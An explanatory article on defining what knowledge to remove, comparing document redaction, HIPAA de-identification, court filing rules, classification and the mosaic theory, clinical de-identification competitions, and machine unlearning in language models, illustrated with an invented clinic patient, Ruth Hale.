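# Specifying what knowledge to remove from a model: lessons from failed redaction

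## What does it take to remove knowledge from a document or a model?

Selective removal means taking chosen information out of something while leaving the rest usable. Archives, hospitals and courts do this with documents, as when an official blacks out an informant's name and releases the rest of the file. More recently, researchers have tried to do it with language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text and store what they learn as billions of numerical weights. Their reasons include privacy requests, copyright claims and the fear that a model could help someone build a weapon. Unlike a name on a page, a fact in a model has no definite location, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can delete it from the weights as one deletes an entry from a database. With both documents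 and models, someone must first decide what to remove and what to keep.

*Redaction* means removing or covering selected parts of a document before release. The National Archives' *Redaction Toolkit*, guidance for British public bodies that answer freedom of information requests, deals with redactions ranging from single words to whole pages. It tells staff to redact a copy so that the original stays complete.

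*De-identification* applies to records about people. *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a 2023 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word for any process that breaks the link between identifying data and the person they describe. A direct identifier, such as a passport number, is enough to identify someone by itself. Quasi-identifiers, such as a postcode or a date of birth, identify a person only when combined with others. NIST reports that research since the mid-1990s has shown that removing identifying details is not enough, although agencies had assumed for decades that it was. According to US health guidance, even correct de-identification leaves a very small risk of identification.

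*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge. *Training-data filtering* removes the target material from the data before the model is trained. Using filtering on a finished model means paying for the whole training run again, so researchers look for cheaper methods. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on unlearning published since 2021.

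### Four steps, and a leak at each

Every removal takes four steps: stating the target, finding its instances, editing them and testing the result. In an invented example, a clinic wants to publish this line from its newsletter without revealing who the patient is: "Ruth Hale, mayor of Arden, began chemotherapy in May, and Ruthie is coping well."

A clerk can follow a redaction instruction perfectly and still expose the person it was meant to protect. If the instruction is to "remove patients' names", the clerk will leave in "Mayor of Arden", which isn't a name but identifies the patient because Arden has only one mayor. The National Archives gives a subtler example, in which one paragraph mentions reports from "overt sources" and the next mentions reports from "covert sources". If a reviewer deletes only the second phrase, readers can guess it from the first.

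**Finding the instances.** The clerk's software uses a list of registered patients, so it marks "Ruth Hale" but misses "Ruthie". The instruction covers the nickname, since a nickname is a name, but the software doesn't recognize co-reference, the use of different expressions for the same person.

**Editing.** When a clerk draws a black rectangle over a name on the screen, the letters remain in the file, where anyone can copy them. The National Archives therefore requires removing the information from the file's bit stream, the raw sequence of data, as well as from the display. On paper, text under marker pen shows when a reader holds the sheet to the light, so the toolkit calls for a second photocopy.

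**Testing.** The clerk checks the finished page for "Ruth Hale", doesn't see the name and releases the page. A search of the underlying file would have caught the hidden letters but missed the mayor and the nickname, because it looks for the same string as the software did. A weak test fails to catch earlier leaks rather than creating new ones.

The leaks need different repairs. A better name-finder would still miss "mayor of Arden", because the phrase isn't a name. A wider instruction would cover the phrase, but it wouldn't delete letters hidden under a rectangle.

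A developer who wants to remove the same fact from a model takes the same steps. They name the target, collect texts that contain it, train the model against those texts, and then ask it what illness Ruth Hale has. Even if the model answers incorrectly, it might still give the correct answer when asked what illness the mayor of Arden has.

### Counting what a detector finds

A detector is the person or program that decides whether a piece of text falls inside the target. Suppose human annotators mark 100 identifying details in a batch of clinic letters, and their marks serve as the gold standard, the answer key for scoring a program. The program flags 120 passages, of which 90 are among the annotators' 100 and 30 are harmless, such as the surname in "Parkinson's disease". Its *recall*, the share of target items that it found, is 90 out of 100, or 90%, so 10 identifying details would stay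 in the letters. Its *precision*, the share of its finds that were target items, is 90 out of 120, or 75%, so removing everything it flagged would also delete 30 passages that should have been kept.

A program with 90% recall can still leave identifying details in most letters. If each letter contains ten details and the program misses them independently, only about 35% of letters (0.9^10) will have all ten removed. Recall also depends on what the annotators were told to mark. If they marked only names, a program can score 100% and still leave in "mayor of Arden", which identifies the patient.

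### The usual recipe for unlearning

The standard recipe uses two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general form, here with plainer labels:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

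Here θ stands for the model's weights, which the procedure adjusts to minimise the whole sum. *D_f* is the forget set, *D_r* is the retain set, and 𝔼 means an average over the examples in each. A loss measures how far the model is from the behaviour its trainer wants. The forget loss is lower when the model does worse on the forget set, and the retain loss is lower when the model does better on the retain set or stays as good as it was. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still describes balancing these two terms as the typical approach.

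The basic choice of forget loss is gradient ascent. The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "chemotherapy" a probability of 0.9 after "Ruth Hale began", the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training normally lowers this loss, and gradient ascent raises it by flipping the sign. Qiu and colleagues explain that a forget set contains many words unrelated to the target, and that raising the loss on all of them damages the model's general ability. This is another case of poor precision, and the retain term is meant to limit the harm.

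According to Zhu and colleagues, the forget set "approximates the domain to be removed" and the retain set approximates the general knowledge to preserve. The formula doesn't define the boundary between the two. The procedure uses only samples from each side, so the boundary depends on which samples someone chose. For their work on hazardous biology and on hacking, Zhu and colleagues followed earlier researchers and used the same retain set, a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText.

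Their results show how much the choice of forget set matters. On Mistral-7B, they compared two forget sets for dangerous biology, one compiled by experts and one written in textbook style by another language model given little more than the word "biosecurity". With the same unlearning method, either set cut accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 67.5% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But accuracy in college medicine fell from 57.8% to 44.3% with the expert set and to 53.6% with the textbook set, a difference that testing only hazardous biology would have missed. A third forget set, for cybersecurity, was built by web scraping and a simple filter. It cut the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 50.2% to 4.5%, while the expert-made set for the same field left that score at 48.2%.

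Most research starts with a given forget set. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier step of turning a request such as "stop reproducing this song" into a list of texts to forget. They searched one training collection for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found that runs of five or more words from the collection covered 94.2% of the song, across at least 147 documents. Copies and quotations of the lyrics appeared in a Python file, a newspaper story about a flash mob and a restaurant review. About a fifth of a song by The Weeknd appeared, in seven-word runs, in a collection older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

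Jha and colleagues then built forget sets with an ordinary keyword search, 50 works at a time, and applied one unlearning method to six models. On average, the models could reproduce 21% fewer passages from the works in the request and 23% fewer from works that nobody had asked to suppress. When the forget sets instead contained exactly the passages later used for testing, the models almost completely stopped reproducing the works in the request, but their reproduction of other works and their general abilities also declined. Even a perfect list of the target text therefore did not limit the effects to that text. A list of verbatim text also omits paraphrases and implications that carry the same information. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) calls the collection that would include all of these the "ideal" forget set.

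### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, distinguish two goals that the word "unlearning" has come to cover. *Removal* eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model's weights. The sure way to do this is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. *Suppression* makes chosen content less likely to appear in the model's output, through either further training or a filter around the model.

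Suppressing information does not remove it, because it may remain in the weights and resurface under an unusual prompt. Suppression can even require the developer to keep the information. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. Its training data included no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it still draws him recognisably because people had shared holiday photographs from Disney World under open licences.

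Information in training data can be observed or latent. Observed information is stated directly, such as a sentence with Susan's phone number. Latent information is not stated, but a model can derive it from patterns in the data. For example, if one text mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. A developer can search for observed information and delete it, but no document states a latent fact, so a model may still be able to derive it after the developer deletes every listed example. Widening the list soon removes too much useful knowledge. A high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but few people would want a model without high school chemistry. Models do make such derivations, at least some of the time. In *Connecting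 the Dots* (2024), one worked out that an unnamed city was Paris.

A model can still reproduce a passage after every exact copy has been deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. They found about 152,000 such passages for the model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted every exact copy of the collected passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. Under a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a collected passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

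Most of that 40% was not latent information in the deeper sense. Liu and colleagues checked a random handful of the surviving passages and found that every one still had near-duplicates in the data, with small differences that had let them past the filter. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The experiment therefore mainly shows a failure to find instances, as with "Ruthie" in the newsletter. However, the models were small, and in a separate test the same researchers found that larger ones were better at reassembling a text from altered fragments.

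Whether a surviving answer counts as a failure depends on the goal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal, where the edited model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw a precisely listed forget set. A model that still answers from other, permitted documents meets that standard, since a retrained model would answer too. A model that only refuses to answer does not, because it can still benefit from the forget set. For example, if unauthorised worked solutions improved its mathematical reasoning, it can decline to repeat them and keep the skill. Yoon, Jun and No classify requests such as "forget Stephen King" separately, because someone must first decide whether the request covers his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations, and that cannot be determined from the training data.

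An advantage of their definition is that one can, in principle, check whether a model meets it by comparing the model with a retrained one. This is rarely possible for large models, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* calls formal certificates of such equivalence impractical. The definition also doesn't serve everyone who asks for a removal. Ruth Hale wants a chatbot to say nothing about her illness, and proof that the developer deleted the clinic's newsletter doesn't help her much if the local paper's story stayed in the data.

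## How do medicine, courts and intelligence agencies define what must be removed?

The clerk in the example of Ruth Hale's newsletter exposed a patient by following an instruction that covered only names. US hospitals, federal courts and intelligence agencies work from more detailed instructions. Hospitals usually remove the identifying details on a set list. Courts use a shorter list and leave part of each item in the document. Intelligence agencies ask what harm a disclosure would do.

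### Medical records: eighteen categories or an expert

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably help someone identify one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains the rule in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). A name is protected health information when it appears on a list of a clinic's patients, but not when it appears in a phone book. Once a hospital has de-identified its records by either of two methods, the rule no longer restricts their use.

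The first method, *Safe Harbor*, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members: names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year and ages over 89; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

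Some categories have exact thresholds. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Otherwise it must replace them with 000, a rule that applied to 17 prefixes under the 2000 census. It must also keep readers from working out a very old patient's exact age. If a patient born in 1910 had an appointment in 2010, the released record should give the year of birth as "on or before 1920". Parts of identifiers must be removed too, including a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number.

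The last of the 18 categories is a catch-all for other identifying details. HHS gives the example of a patient whose listed occupation is "current President of State University", and a hospital would have to remove "mayor of Arden" for the same reason. Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. A hospital would fail this condition if it released the record of an unusually large multiple birth that it knew the press had covered. But knowing of published studies in which researchers re-identified patients does not count as actual knowledge. HHS meant Safe Harbor to be simple and does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills. The condition therefore gives little protection against a link that nobody at the hospital has noticed.

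Even a detailed list needs interpretation. HHS lets a hospital keep the words "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes if nothing there shows whether they refer to a home address or the site of a car accident. Doctors' names can usually stay too. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008), Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues wrote that HIPAA's category of names covers full and partial names "but not initials", but HHS wrote the opposite in 2012. They also chose to remove several things that HIPAA does not list, including clinicians' names, patients' ethnicity and holidays such as Ramadan, which can reveal a date or a patient's background.

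The second method, *expert determination*, replaces the list with a judgement of risk. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert considers what the expected recipient could learn by combining the records with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical limit on the risk and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree.

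An expert asks whether a detail stays the same over time, whether public sources list it next to people's names, and how many people share it. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, gender and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, gender and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. The risk also depends on how easily a recipient can get data to match against the patient details. When HHS wrote its guidance, a copy of the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient details were riskier to release in North Carolina. Because such conditions change, some experts put an end date on their approval.

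An expert can approve details that Safe Harbor forbids. For example, one release might give exact locations with ages in five-year bands, and another might give exact ages with only rough locations. The expert has to make sure nobody can merge the two releases.

### Court filings: partial removal

The public can read most US federal court filings online. Under Civil Rule 5.2, whose current text appears on PACER, the courts' online records service, anyone who files a document may include only the last four digits of a Social Security, taxpayer or financial account number, only the year of a birth date, and only the initials of a child. The corresponding rule for criminal cases, as given in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 49.1*, also limits home addresses to the city and state.

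Courts allow the fragments that HHS rejects because the two rules have different purposes. The HHS rule is meant to hide who the patient is, while courts usually want the public to know who is suing whom and let adults take part anonymously only in exceptional cases. The court rule protects children and makes identity theft harder, but it leaves adults' names and diagnoses in the file unless a judge orders otherwise.

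The rule does not require filers to redact the official record of a state court case or of a government agency's proceedings, an account number that identifies property the government wants to seize, or papers that prisoners without lawyers file to challenge their detention. In Social Security and immigration cases, the courts restrict access instead. Anyone can read the full file at the courthouse, but online, people outside the case can see only the docket and the court's decisions. People who file their own details unredacted and not under seal waive the rule's protection for those details.

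An exemption can expose information that the rule protects elsewhere. In one case published on the court-records website Justia, a child's full name was already public because the case had started in a state court, whose record was exempt from the rule. The judge still ordered the parties to use initials from then on, to limit further loss of privacy.

The courts are now reconsidering whether filings should include partial Social Security numbers. The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would remove Social Security and other taxpayer numbers completely from civil and criminal filings. The drafters concluded that even four digits help identity thieves and that neither the parties nor the courts need them in those filings. Bankruptcy courts would keep the last four digits because they have a special need for them.

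The draft would also replace children's initials with pseudonyms, as the Department of Justice (2024) proposed in a letter. The department explained that people who sexually exploit children sometimes track court filings to find and harass their victims. Victims' lawyers also asked for the pseudonyms to be gender-neutral, because a child's gender, combined with the names of nearby adults, makes the child easier to identify. The drafters recommend gender-neutral pseudonyms where feasible but do not require them, because prosecutors need to state the child's gender to prove some offences. The changes could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest.

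### Classified information: expected harm

US intelligence agencies classify information under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order remains in force, and the office that oversees classification cites it in a notice on appeals (ISOO, 2026). An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight subject categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. The official must also conclude that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

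The order also limits officials' discretion. They may not classify something to hide a crime or prevent embarrassment, and they should not classify it at all if they have significant doubt about the need. They must set a date or event for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away, with exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The agency must declassify the information earlier if it stops meeting the standard. The same text can therefore require removal at one time and not later, whereas the courts' rule covers Social Security numbers for as long as it is in force.

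The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification and that no single item reveals. For example, a staff travel list and a list of the dates on which an agency received secret reports might each be harmless, but together they could show who collected the reports. An official could publish one list and withhold the other.

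### The mosaic argument

The compilation rule applies to items that someone has already put together. Agencies also refuse to release single, harmless-looking items because an adversary might combine them with others. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, calls it a basic precept of intelligence gathering that separate pieces of information can be worth more together than apart. The conclusion that Carlos was in Philadelphia likewise came from combining two harmless texts.

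The dispute usually arises under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records but allows agencies to withhold some, including those that are properly classified. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers in a Cold War programme on mind control. The CIA could also withhold the names of their institutions, since a knowledgeable reader could use these to identify the researchers. The court reasoned that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter greatly to someone with a broader view.

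In 1982, according to the appeals court in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), FBI director William Webster described a test of the bureau's own records called Operation Mosaic. He reviewed how a reader could learn about sensitive FBI sources by combining innocuous FOIA releases with later releases or personal knowledge. In 2017, Judge Randolph Moss accepted a mosaic argument for withholding notes that the FBI makes while processing FOIA requests (FOIA Advisor, 2017). The FBI could withhold the notes only case by case, where releasing them could let a skilled requester piece together protected information.

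Critics of the mosaic theory accept that separate documents can reveal a secret when combined. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but points out that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen finds it "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in ways that are "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse, and that they asserted it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A judge who reads one document cannot see what else an adversary has, and the agency can refuse to explain by claiming that the explanation would itself complete the picture. Almost any document could be a missing piece, so the argument by itself sets no limit on withholding. Pozen wants judges to scrutinise such claims more closely, and Moss's case-by-case approach is one way to do so.

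### One paragraph under three rules

Suppose that Ruth Hale secretly works for a US intelligence agency. Her clinic's notes contain this paragraph, which later becomes an exhibit in a civil lawsuit and part of an agency report:

"Ruth Hale, mayor of Arden, born 4 March 1961, started chemotherapy under Dr Osei on 9 May 2024. Her son Tom Hale, aged 12, came with her. She paid from account 55501234. She wants to be well by June, when she next meets the foreign harbour official who tells her which ships carry missiles."

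| Detail | Safe Harbor | Civil Rule 5.2 | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Hale, mayor of Arden | removed | kept | disputable |
| born 4 March 1961 | "born 1961" | "born 1961" | kept |
| chemotherapy under Dr Osei | kept | kept | kept |
| 9 May 2024 | "2024" | kept | kept |
| Tom Hale, aged 12 | "aged 12" | "T.H., aged 12" | kept |
| account 55501234 | removed | "account 1234" | kept |
| June meeting with the harbour official | only "June" removed | kept | removed |

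Safe Harbor hides the patient's identity but leaves in most of the military secret, unless the clinic knows that the meeting could identify her. Under the court rule, anyone can read about the mayor's cancer. Tom's initials give him little protection because the sentence before them names his mother, and a pseudonym would have the same problem. The harm test removes the meeting but leaves the medical details to other laws, because releasing them would not obviously damage national security.

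Two officials could apply the harm test correctly and still disagree about Hale's name. One might classify it because a foreign intelligence service could follow her to the harbour official. The other might see no harm in naming a mayor once the last sentence has been removed.

### What lists miss and where judgements differ

Anyone who applies Civil Rule 5.2 to Hale's account number will write "1234". That consistency is the main advantage of a closed list, but the list can cover only the dangers its drafters expected. In 2004, the drafters of the court rules considered including employer identification numbers, which the US tax agency issues to businesses and to families with domestic staff, but left them out after one member said people used them only to file taxes.

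People now also use these numbers to open bank accounts and apply for credit. According to the Judicial Conference, the tax agency's filters caught almost 8,000 confirmed cases of business identity theft between January 2017 and August 2019, involving $384 million in fraudulent refund claims. The 2026 draft would add the numbers to the list, at least 24 years after the drafters left them off. The Department of Justice would still prefer to leave them out because it has found no evidence of fraud involving them.

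Judges can fill such gaps in individual cases, but someone has to spot the detail before it becomes public. The committee note to the criminal rule, printed in the U.S. Code (2015), mentions driver's licence numbers and alien registration numbers as unlisted details that may need protection.

An open standard can cover a danger that nobody listed, but it also leads to disagreements like the one over Hale's name. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Lauren Harper writes that the CIA often insists on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release. Harper blames a lack of objective standards and wants a strict definition of "damage to the national security". The order's instruction not to classify in cases of significant doubt has not prevented what Harper calls "rampant" overclassification,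 probably in part because it doesn't affect officials who have no doubt.

Agencies reduce these disagreements by turning judgements into lists. The executive order requires them to write classification guides that set out how other staff should mark particular kinds of information. Staff who follow a guide, or who copy or summarise material that is already classified, make "derivative" decisions and do not need the authority to classify new information. In 2017, the last year for which Harper found government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. Guides can go out of date, so the order requires agency heads to review them periodically.

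## How much do people and programs miss when they look for identifiers?

Safe Harbor lists what to remove, but someone still has to find each item in notes full of misspellings and private abbreviations. Since 2006, researchers have measured how well programs do this through *shared tasks*, competitions in which every team works on the same records and the organisers score the results against one gold standard. The best programs find more than nine in ten identifiers in notes like those their developers studied, but many do much worse on unfamiliar notes. Even a low miss rate affects many records, because one record can contain dozens of identifiers.

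### Three competitions on hospital notes

Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits (2007), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification*, describe the first competition, which they ran for i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research project. They used 889 discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from the US network Partners Healthcare. A program marked likely identifiers, and three annotators then checked every record in turn and discussed their disagreements. The resulting gold standard had about 19,500 items in eight categories: patients, doctors, hospitals, locations, dates, phone numbers, identification numbers and ages above 90. Safe Harbor does not list doctors or hospitals, but the organisers included them because many institutions consider them identifying.

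The organisers then replaced each real identifier with an invented one. They made most names by shuffling syllables, which produced hospital names such as "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial", so that programs could not find them by looking them up in a dictionary. They also named some patients and doctors after diseases and treatments, to test whether a program could remove the name "Dr Huntington" without also removing "Huntington's disease". Seven teams developed their programs on 669 of the records and submitted 16 sets of results for the other 220.

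Such competitions usually rank programs by *F1*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The program from the earlier example, with 90% recall and 75% precision, would have an F1 score of 0.82. F1 gives equal weight to missed names and needlessly deleted words, so it is only a rough guide to privacy. A program with 99% precision and 85% recall scores 0.91, and so does one with 85% precision and 99% recall, but the first leaves 15 times as many identifiers in the text.

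In 2006, the best programs scored above 0.98 when the organisers counted word by word. Scores were lower when a program had to mark each whole identifier exactly. The programs differed more in recall than in precision, since nearly all used patterns that rarely matched harmless text but missed identifiers in unexpected formats.

The second competition, i2b2/UTHealth in 2014, used 1,304 records of 296 diabetic patients. Each patient had several records from different dates, which together give a reader more chances to work out who the patient is. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports 28,867 annotated items, or about 22 per record. The organisers widened the target beyond HIPAA's list to 25 subcategories, including professions and ages below 90.

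Ten teams entered. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) reports that three of them scored above 0.90, and that the best score was 0.936 on the full target and 0.957 on HIPAA's categories alone. Stubbs and Uzuner, who prepared the records, report a best score of 0.964 and an average of 0.872. Their best score probably differs from the survey's because they counted matches differently.

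Stubbs and Uzuner also scored their human annotators. Two trained people marked each record separately, then the organisers settled the differences and proofread the result. The individual annotators averaged a word-by-word F1 of 0.927 against that final version. The programs were scored on whole items, so the results are only loosely comparable, but one careful reader apparently did about as well as a good program. Uzuner and colleagues had noted in 2007 that people make mistakes at this task and that some studies found programs at least as accurate.

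The third competition, CEGS N-GRID in 2016, moved to psychiatry, using 1,000 notes that again came from Partners (Heider and Meystre, 2024, *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing*). Psychiatric notes contain more text about patients' lives and more identifiers than most medical records. In the first track, the organisers ran existing programs on the notes without retraining or adjusting them. The best program scored 0.799, the fifth 0.527 and the seventh 0.186.

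In the second track, teams could first train their programs on annotated psychiatric notes. The best score rose to 0.914, and even the tenth team reached 0.718. A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology's graduate school in Shenzhen won both tracks, and its score was more than 11 points higher with training on psychiatric notes.

Heider and Meystre write that the psychiatric collection "has since been removed from circulation due to privacy concerns". The organisers had replaced the identifiers they found with invented ones, so the concern could have been identifiers they missed or the life stories that remained. Heider and Meystre do not say which, so the withdrawal does not prove that the de-identification failed. In 2018, Yogarajan and colleagues already described the collection as not openly available, which could mean that the organisers had withdrawn it or had not yet released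 it widely.

### What the programs missed

Programs in the 2006 competition had the most trouble with locations and phone numbers. The program that did best on locations completely missed 38 of the 119 in the test records. One reason was that the training records contained only 144 locations, compared with 5,167 dates. Locations also come with fewer clues. Phrases such as "admitted to" or "Medical Center" signal a hospital, but little in a sentence signals that the next word is a town.

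Phone numbers have a standard format, but doctors often don't follow it. The program that did best on phone numbers missed extensions such as "x549", a pager number with its digits grouped unusually, and an area code written after the number. Dates were sometimes hard to identify too, because "9/10" can be a day or a medical measurement.

Invented names caused less trouble than the organisers expected, because a program can recognise an unknown word as a name from the words around it. Names that are also ordinary words were harder. For example, the top programs tended to miss the surname in "Ettrent Can".

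In 2014 and 2016, programs often did worst at finding professions, such as "Mayor of Arden", even though the organisers had added professions to the target. None of five leading teams in 2014 scored above 0.69 on professions, while the winner scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on dates, ages, names and contact details. Machine-learning programs generally do badly on rare categories because they have few examples to learn from, and people can describe a job in many ways.

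Programs in these competitions lose points for removing a doctor's name but labeling it as a patient's, even though that error doesn't leak the name. However, the winning team in 2014 found that 69.7% of its 1,161 errors were complete misses, and another team reported 64%. Typing errors caused some of the misses in 2016, such as "Hancevillewith", where a place name ran into the next word. Abbreviations such as "Su" for Sunday were also hard to tell from medical shorthand.

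### From missed items to leaking records

As with the clinic letters, a detector that finds most identifiers can still leave something in most records. If a detector has recall *r*, a record contains *n* identifiers and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one identifier remains is:

$$P(\text{at least one left}) = 1 - r^{n}$$

The 2014 records had about 22 identifiers each. With a recall of 98%, the chance of a completely clean record is 0.98²² ≈ 0.64, so about 36% of records would keep at least one identifier. Other levels of recall give these results:

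| Recall per item | Records with at least one identifier left (22 per record) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Yogarajan and colleagues report that people in the field accept 95% accuracy as a rule of thumb. If accuracy here means recall, about two records in three would still contain at least one missed identifier. Getting that share below 5% would take a recall of about 99.8%, or one miss in every 430 identifiers.

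A leftover identifier does not always reveal the patient. Heider and Meystre point out that a patient's name is more revealing than a doctor's, and a doctor's name more revealing than a hospital's. The calculation counts all of them equally.

It also assumes that misses fall independently, which they rarely do. In 100 records with 22 identifiers each, a recall of 98% means 44 misses among 2,200 identifiers. If the misses are scattered at random, about 36 records leak, because some contain more than one miss. With the same recall, as few as 2 records could leak if the misses are all in those two, or as many as 44 if each miss is in a different record.

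Real misses tend to cluster, because a program that misses "Ruthie" once will usually miss it again a few lines later for the same reason. An unusual writing style can also cause misses throughout a note. Clustering lowers the number of patients affected, but each of them loses more privacy. For example, a surname the program does not recognise may remain in every paragraph.

Differences in record length have a similar effect. If half the records have two identifiers and the other half have 42, the average is still 22, but the formula gives leaks in 31% of records instead of 36%. Nearly all of those leaks would be in the long records, which usually belong to the patients with the most complicated histories.

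Uzuner and colleagues knew of no strict standard for how many misses a hospital's ethics board should tolerate. Hospitals often released de-identified notes only to researchers who signed an agreement not to identify anyone. The agreement protected patients whose details the detector had missed, but it also delayed research and discouraged some sharing.

### Local names at Texas Children's Hospital

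Many newer detectors are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions, so a hospital can change what they look for by rewriting a paragraph instead of annotating thousands of examples. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording of the target matters, using 100 notes about 96 children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three annotators trained by a children's cancer specialist marked 5,322 identifiers, of which 72% were dates and 22% were names.

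In the same basic prompt to eight language models, the researchers listed Safe Harbor's 18 categories with examples and asked for the note back with a label in place of each identifier. They counted an identifier as found if its text no longer appeared in the output, whatever the label. For comparison, they ran two purpose-built detectors, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII, and two simpler programs that relied wholly or partly on fixed patterns.

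Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 score, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. OpenMed PII found 80.1% of the identifiers and TiDE found 75.9%. TiDE normally uses a list of each patient's known details, but the researchers withheld it so that every detector had the same information. TiDE found fewer than half of the phone numbers, partly because staff pager codes and internal extensions don't look like ordinary phone numbers. The four leading language models found nearly all of the phone numbers, since the surrounding words usually show what the digits are for.

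Sonnet 4.6 still missed 211 items in the main run, and 61 of them were identifiers that only someone familiar with the hospital would recognise. These included 38 abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities such as Mark Wallace Tower, and eight department or clinic codes. Models typically misclassified "TCH" as a medical abbreviation. Palacios and colleagues argue that Safe Harbor's catch-all category covers these terms, because a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child.

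The researchers then added four categories to the instructions: staff names next to professional credentials, pager numbers, the names and abbreviations of institutions, and the names of buildings. With these instructions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 13 of the 61 local identifiers, so naming the categories recovered the other 48 (79%). Its average recall for all identifiers over five runs rose from 95.8% to 97.5%.

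The longer instructions also led the model to delete more harmless text, such as clock times, laboratory results and drug doses, and precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. A third version added examples of what to keep, which raised precision to 82.9% but lowered recall to 96.9%. The model needed examples of both what to delete and what to keep, just as unlearning needs both a forget set and a retain set.

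The 79% is probably higher than a hospital could expect on new notes. Palacios and colleagues wrote the extra instructions after studying Sonnet 4.6's mistakes on these same 100 notes, so they already knew what to name. The instructions also did not help every model, and MiniMax M2.5's recall fell by 14 points when it received the four new categories.

Some of the models' apparent false alarms were real identifiers that the annotators had missed. The models removed 414 pieces of text that looked like identifiers but that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 examples, covering 22 different terms, from the ten notes with the largest disagreements and confirmed that all 49 were real identifiers. They included hospital abbreviations, building names and codes for operating rooms.

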